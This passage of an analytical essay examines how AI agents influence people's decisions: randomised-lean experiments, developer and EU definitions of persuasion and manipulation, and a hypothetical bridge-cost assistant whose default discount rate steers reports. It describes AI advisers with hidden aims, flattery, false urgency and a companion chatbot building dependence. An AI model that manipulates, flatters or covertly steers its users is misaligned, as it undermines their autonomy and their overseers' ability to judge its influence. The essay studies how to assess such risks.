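The donors also differed from the analysts because they started with a preference. They knew roughly how much they wanted to keep, and the amount they named before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they finally gave. Few people have a prior preference about whether to weight farms by production. Donors also had to enter the figure themselves, whereas the analyst's agent wrote the code, and its choice stood unless the analyst objected.

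The AI's goal also matters. The AIs that raised more money than professional canvassers had instructions to persuade people to donate, and Nonalgorithmic describes large shifts in people's preferences when advisers had hidden aims. By contrast, Maier and colleagues told their AI only to stay on topic and discuss the decision.

The time people spend with an AI may also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human persuaders who had either helped or misled participants earlier. A record of helping made the AIs more persuasive but not the humans. The donors talked to their AI for about four minutes, too short a time for it to build much of a record. The analysts spent an hour with an agent that wrote working code in front of them. Seeing the code work may have made them more willing to accept the agent's views on method, where they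 could not observe success.

### Why asking people doesn't work

Asking people how far an AI influenced them would be much easier, but their answers can overstate or understate its influence. Donors called the AI's advice convincing, but it made no clear difference to what they gave. The analysts followed the agent on most of their choices, although a coin flip had set its position. Yet 52% of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in their justifications. According to KIberblick, nobody guessed that the agent's position had been set in advance, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

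Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory isn't the explanation. They probably weren't lying either. Professionals normally justify a method by its merits, and few would write "my colleague suggested it" in a report, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% denied the agent's influence. An analyst who wrote that difference-in-differences allows for lasting differences between farms gave a true and respectable reason. If the coin had landed the other way, she might have given an equally respectable reason for the other method. To report the agent's influence accurately, she would have to know what she would have done in that case, which she can't observe.

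People had this difficulty long before AI. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. Both groups' valuations followed the false prices equally closely. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. Their experience with houses helped them give a better explanation for a valuation that the listed price had shaped.

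When an AI acts without consulting people, they may be unable to report how it affected the result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold participants' belongings, with no intervention allowed once trading began. In two of the four runs, some participants had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others had agents based on Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents got clearly worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for those with stronger agents. Of the 28 people who had both kinds in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker agent. Participants could not see what deal the other agent would have made in the same run.

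In the donation experiment, participants who thought their adviser had agreed with them more also tended to rate the adviser as less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a person. A developer who relied on such ratings would mostly learn whether people liked their adviser, rather than how far it had influenced them.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. To test either change with the counterfactual measure, researchers could again set the leans by coin flip, add the change, and see whether the 72 points fell. The comparison between groups is necessary because an analyst might feel more independent after reading both arguments and still follow the lean just as often.

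The comparison can't establish what happened in a single report. The analyst who signed off on the training programme could rerun his study with the other comparison group to find out whether his conclusion depended on the agent's choice. But he couldn't find out whether he would have chosen differently himself, because he has already read and endorsed the agent's reasons.

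## What each definition does to an AI risk assessment

Before releasing an agent, a company has to decide which kinds of influence to test for. It usually takes its list from the law or from its own safety framework, a published document that describes the dangers the company watches for and how it will respond to them. These texts define persuasion and manipulation differently, so the same model may pass under one definition and fail under another.

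### What OpenAI has counted as persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named persuasion as one of four risks the company would track, along with cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and models acting on their own. OpenAI described it as the risk that model-generated content would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. The company was worried in large part because strong persuasion usually takes a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, while a model could produce any content within its abilities at almost no cost.

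The framework set four levels by comparing models with human persuaders. A low-level model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-level model matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical stranger. A high-level model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-level model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that it still rated above medium after adding safeguards.

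By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month the company stopped tracking persuasion. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, and the harm must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021 and must be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of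 misuse.

The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions tend to shift slowly and people can change them back. Persuasion is also hard to measure against the 2023 scale. The AIs in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues were much more persuasive than the scale's typical stranger, but we can't tell from the trials whether they had reached the high level, because nobody knows how many points a country-wide change agent would shift opinion.

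Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators and no longer as a core risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers that it studies but does not yet track. The research category for long-range autonomy still covers a small part of persuasion, social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attack.

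In May 2026 persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework describes this risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with examples such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one remains the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the older framework too, but the plans it described concern monitoring, alignment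 and security, and do not mention persuasion.

### Harmful manipulation at Google and in European rules

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, sets a threshold for manipulative capabilities. A model reaches it if those capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google classifies this as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to do harm. It calls the threshold exploratory and advises against very costly measures to prevent theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

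The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines harmful manipulation more broadly, as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI wrote its own definition partly to comply with this code, but left out beliefs and did not mention decision-makers. OpenAI's wording could cover both, but an assessor who used its examples as a checklist would look for campaigns aimed at voters and might never examine an AI assistant that a politician trusts.

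Signing the code is voluntary, whereas Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is a ban. It applies to a system that uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm to them or others must result or be reasonably likely.

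Because an effect is enough, the company need not intend the distortion. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans add that a system may be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training. European law thus takes a side in the philosophers' dispute over whether manipulation requires intent, and its ban can cover unintended manipulation. The Commission also exempts lawful persuasion, which is close to rational persuasion because it is open about its aims and gives people accurate information that they can weigh for themselves.

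The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that governments draw on. It discusses influence and manipulation under malicious use, in the same chapter as cyberattacks, and treats risks to human autonomy separately as a systemic risk, alongside effects on jobs. The autonomy section includes uncritical trust in AI outputs and dependence on AI companions, risks that can arise without a malicious user.

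### The five cases under the official wording

Most of these texts concern harm on a larger scale than any harm to the debater, the analyst, the minister, the shopper or the companion's user. The table therefore ignores scale and shows whether each person is influenced in the way the wording describes. It omits OpenAI's 2025 framework because that framework has no category for any of them.

| Case | OpenAI, persuasion (2023) | Google, harmful manipulation | EU code, harmful manipulation | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bengio and colleagues, human autonomy |
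|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Analyst | Disputed | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Minister | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Shopper | No | No | No | No | No |
| Companion's user | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

Only the 2023 definition covers the debater, who changed her mind after hearing good arguments for a congestion charge. It counts the most respectable of the five cases as an example of the danger. OpenAI did this because a model that can write her an honest case can also write a dishonest one for somebody else. But under this definition, a model that explains things better also scores as riskier.

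The analyst read his agent's report and believed it, which fits the 2023 wording. But an assessor using that framework would measure how convincing the report is, and a report that used the other comparison group might have been just as convincing. If so, a trial comparing the two would find no difference in persuasiveness, even if their conclusions differed on whether the training programme raised wages. It is also debatable whether the analyst's autonomy suffered, because he substituted the agent's judgment for his own without noticing but still had the skill to check it.

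On a literal reading, the 2023 definition covers the minister, because she orders an evacuation based on a sentence that a model generated. But the framework measures how persuasive content is, and she would not have acted on the same sentence from an unfamiliar source. Under the EU code, she is the kind of high-stakes decision-maker that assessors should worry about, but honest advice does not meet the code's requirement of distortion. An assessor might include her case anyway, because anyone who took control of her AI could use her trust in it to get a town evacuated. That argument is weaker under Google's threshold, which requires the capability itself to be manipulative. Article 5 requires a manipulative technique, and her AI did not use one.

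The case of the companion chatbot's user fits the EU code's definition best. A company planned the influence, tailored it to him over months of conversation and did not tell him how it worked, and it presumably treats its other customers the same way. Under Google's framework, the company itself would have to count as the party misusing the model, and it isn't obvious that his conversations with the chatbot are a high-stakes context. Under Article 5, the outcome probably depends on how serious the harm is. Mild unease when he can't reach the app is not significant harm, but a breakdown might be. The 2023 definition would cover anything the chatbot talked him into, but it is hard to describe his growing attachment to it as being convinced of something.

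No column covers the shopper whose agent favours washing machines in the top row. A subliminal technique works on a person's mind, so the term doesn't fit a preference that affected only the agent's choice, even though she can't perceive it. The test in Article 5 also depends on whether she took a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken, and she had handed that decision to the agent. The gap is more serious than this example suggests, because agents make much larger choices in the same way.

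### One assistant, three assessments

Suppose a company wants to release an AI assistant for engineers who work for local councils. One of its tasks is to compare the cost of repairing an old bridge with the cost of replacing it. Repairs cost $4 million now, another $4 million after 20 years, and another $4 million after 40 years. A new bridge costs $7 million and lasts 60 years.

To compare them, someone has to choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less for each year it is delayed. At 2%, the three repairs are equivalent to spending $8.5 million today, so replacing the bridge is cheaper. At 5%, they are equivalent to $6.1 million, so repairing it is cheaper. The two options cost the same at about 3.5%. Competent economists defend rates above and below that figure, and no rule requires these councils to use a particular one. If no one specifies a rate, the assistant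 nearly always uses 5%.

The company's first assessment is an attitude-change trial. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King 2026) describes nine such studies by Google DeepMind, with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to talk to an AI or to join a comparison group without one. They then recorded attitudes again and observed participants' choices in areas such as investment and dietary supplements. The imaginary company asks 1,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that councils should replace old bridges instead of repairing them. Half then discuss the question with the assistant, which explains both sides fairly, and half chat with it about something else. Afterwards the two groups' average opinions differ by less than a point, so the assistant passes.

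Next the company tests for manipulative techniques. King uses *efficacy* for an AI's success in changing minds and *propensity* for how often it tries manipulative tactics. DeepMind's researchers measured propensity by counting such tactics in transcripts from models with and without instructions to manipulate. Models used them most when told to. The company's assessors read 2,000 of the assistant's conversations and look for flattery, false urgency, appeals to guilt and invented facts. They find almost none, even when they ask the assistant to use them, so it passes again.

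The last assessment is a randomised-lean test in delegated work, like the one on the fifty analysts. The company asks 200 engineers to prepare a bridge report with the assistant, and a coin flip decides whether each engineer's copy favours a rate of 2% or 5%. The 5% rate is used in 85% of the reports when the assistant favours it, and in 20% when the assistant favours 2%. The lean has an effect of 65 percentage points, and it often reverses the recommendation. If the company had set a limit of, say, 20 points for choices that decide how councils spend public money, the assistant would fail.

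These results are compatible. In the attitude trial, people asked the assistant about bridges and got a balanced answer. Most of the engineers never asked about the discount rate, so they never got the balanced answer the assistant would have given. The search for manipulative techniques found none because the entry "Discount rate: 5%" in a table of assumptions is accurate, polite and in plain view.

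The 65 points measure how readily engineers follow whichever rate the company has the assistant favor. The assessors also run the ordinary assistant 100 times, without added instructions, and it chooses 5% in 96 runs. If engineers working alone would have split evenly between the two rates, releasing the assistant might raise the share who use 5% from half to about 85%. If 85% of them would have used 5% anyway, releasing it would hardly change the total. A failed test shows that the assistant could steer a great deal of public spending, but to know whether it will, the company has to compare engineers who use the assistant with engineers who don't.

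Each kind of failure would need different safeguards. If the assistant had shifted opinions strongly in the first trial, the company could ban campaigners from using it and watch for networks of accounts that spread the same message. If it had relied on guilt or false urgency, the company could retrain it and change whatever had rewarded those tactics. Neither response would change the discount rate. OpenAI prefers to address harmful manipulation by monitoring after release. That wouldn't help much either, at least if the monitoring looks for influence operations, because it would find only engineers asking for cost comparisons.

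Addressing the discount rate means changing how the assistant does the job. It could ask which rate to use before it starts, or report that its recommendation reverses at 3.5%. A council could set its own rate in the instructions and have a second model from another developer repeat the analysis. The company would have to repeat the coin-flip test to check that a change had worked, because engineers may well click past a question about discount rates.

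Running such tests for every task would be expensive. King reports that an AI's success at manipulation in one area did not predict its success in another. Leans may also vary by area, in which case a good result on bridges would be poor evidence about hospital budgets. DeepMind plans to study how the ability to act as an agent affects manipulation. That would bring its tests closer to delegated work, but they would still miss the discount rate if they looked only for manipulation.

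### Whether to widen the definition

A developer has good reasons not to call the discount rate persuasion. Every assistant has to use some rate, and any default will influence someone, so a definition that included defaults would make every useful model a persuasion risk. If every model crosses the threshold, a company can't use it to decide which one to hold back. Attitude trials and counts of manipulative tactics measure something specific about a particular model, and a bad result shows the developer what to fix. A definition limited to manipulation also excludes the debater's AI, which did nothing wrong, so developers have no incentive to make their models worse at explaining things.

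However, a narrow definition doesn't guarantee a measurable threshold. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, and Google's single level depends on judgments about which contexts are high-stakes and how much change is substantial. The coin-flip test gives a measure that is at least as clear. It has no agreed limit, but a company could choose one for each type of decision, as it might choose a tolerable rate of coding errors.

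The main argument for a wide definition is that it covers the ways AI is likely to influence people. The effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly fade within months, and Tadepalli found little sign that AIs are persuading people on a large scale outside experiments. Meanwhile, many workers already hand whole tasks to AI. If AIs change what people do mainly by working for them and earning their trust, an assessment limited to eloquence and trickery misses the more important route. The LessWrong post about the politician used "persuasion" broadly for this reason. A wide category may also prompt assessors to look for dangers that nobody has yet described precisely. In his post objecting to dropping persuasion, thezvi called it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail".

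A single wide category suggests the wrong remedies. A developer that learns its model is "too persuasive" may train it to write less fluently or to hedge more, but the engineers would still get 5%. A combined score could also hide the problem, because an assistant with excellent results in the first two assessments might have an acceptable average.

Others would use "persuasion" only for changing minds through communication, and assess separately whether people defer to an AI more than it deserves. The commenter on the LessWrong post reached roughly this position, and Bengio and colleagues divide the topic similarly, with separate sections on manipulation and autonomy. An assessment of deference could measure how often people follow an AI when it is right and when it is wrong, how strongly its leanings affect the work they give it, and whether they would notice if it started to fail. It would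 also have to examine the AI itself, including whether it has undisclosed aims.

One advantage of this approach is that the verdict can be favourable. An assessor could check the AI's record on storms and the minister's independent sources, and conclude that her deference is entirely sensible. A manipulation test would find no manipulation in her case, but that wouldn't show whether she was right to follow the advice. The approach also handles the shopper easily, because an assessor can ask how far her agent's lean affects what she buys without first showing that someone wronged her or changed her mind.

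Assessing persuasion and deference as separate risks has its own dangers. A chatbot may win a man's trust with flattery and later use that trust when it manages his savings, and a team that studies persuasion could assume that the team studying deference had covered this. OpenAI's framework is also a discouraging precedent. When the company removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, it promised to address it by other means, but those means did not include a level of risk at which it would hold back a model. Deference could similarly be widely accepted as important without anyone being required to act on it.

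Even so, separate assessments seem the best fit for the council assistant, which is harmless as a persuader but does steer the engineers' work. A company that used only the narrow definition would release it without further review, while one that used only the wide definition would recognize a problem but might try to fix it by changing how the assistant talks to the engineers. Separate assessments are worthwhile only if the one for deference has its own tests and limits, and a bad result can delay a release.

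### Many small handovers

The assistant's seemingly minor lean could lead to large losses. If 2% later turns out to have been the better rate, each bridge that a council repaired instead of replacing cost $1.5 million more than necessary, and the excess for 700 such bridges would be over $1 billion. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions losses of $1 billion as an example of severe harm, but only if they arise from a single incident. These losses would build up through several hundred competent reports over many years.

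Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future through changes of this kind, without any AI seizing power or anyone being deceived. They note that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers, ideas needed people to spread them, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that depends on its citizens has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles, and it is uncertain whether voting and consumer choice alone would keep these systems serving people.

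Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a firm or country that keeps people in roles that AI could fill more cheaply may fall behind those that don't. Losses of human influence in one area can also speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to demand a share of that wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and could happen even if no individual AI behaved badly.

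One objection is that people would still have the right to intervene. A legislature could set the discount rate for bridges tomorrow, and no assistant could prevent it. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, this authority may be formal rather than real, since the officials who would have to spot the problem and draft the law might be relying on the same assistants. The objection still has some force, because a good assistant might be the first to point out that hundreds of councils are using the same questionable assumption, and AI could make governments better informed and more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast about whole societies, and experiments on individual users can't confirm it. The study of fifty analysts supports only one step of the argument, that people can keep the final say while an agent's leanings determine much of what they sign.

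If the forecast is even partly right, testing models one at a time isn't enough. The same bias in an assistant's answers matters more when most councils use that assistant than when they use ten that disagree, and an assessor who tests a single model before release can't know which will happen. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to monitor society as well, for example by tracking how much economic activity and government decision-making depend on AI.

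An AI that only completes tasks may still govern people when it is widely used. A single self-driving car doesn't govern anyone, because its passenger still chooses where to go. But if every car in a city runs the same software, and it sends them all down the same shortcut, the cars together determine which street gets the traffic. This happens even though each car is only completing a task and nobody asked for the software to plan the city. Similarly, the council assistant writes one report at a time, but its reports together influence how a country maintains its bridges.

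People could all agree that humans should stay in charge and still not know whether they are. To find out, an assessor would have to measure how much the combined result depends on the assistant's leaning, then check whether anyone with the authority to change that leaning knows it exists. For example, a legislature could take back the decision about discount rates with a single clause, but only if someone noticed that an assistant had been making it.
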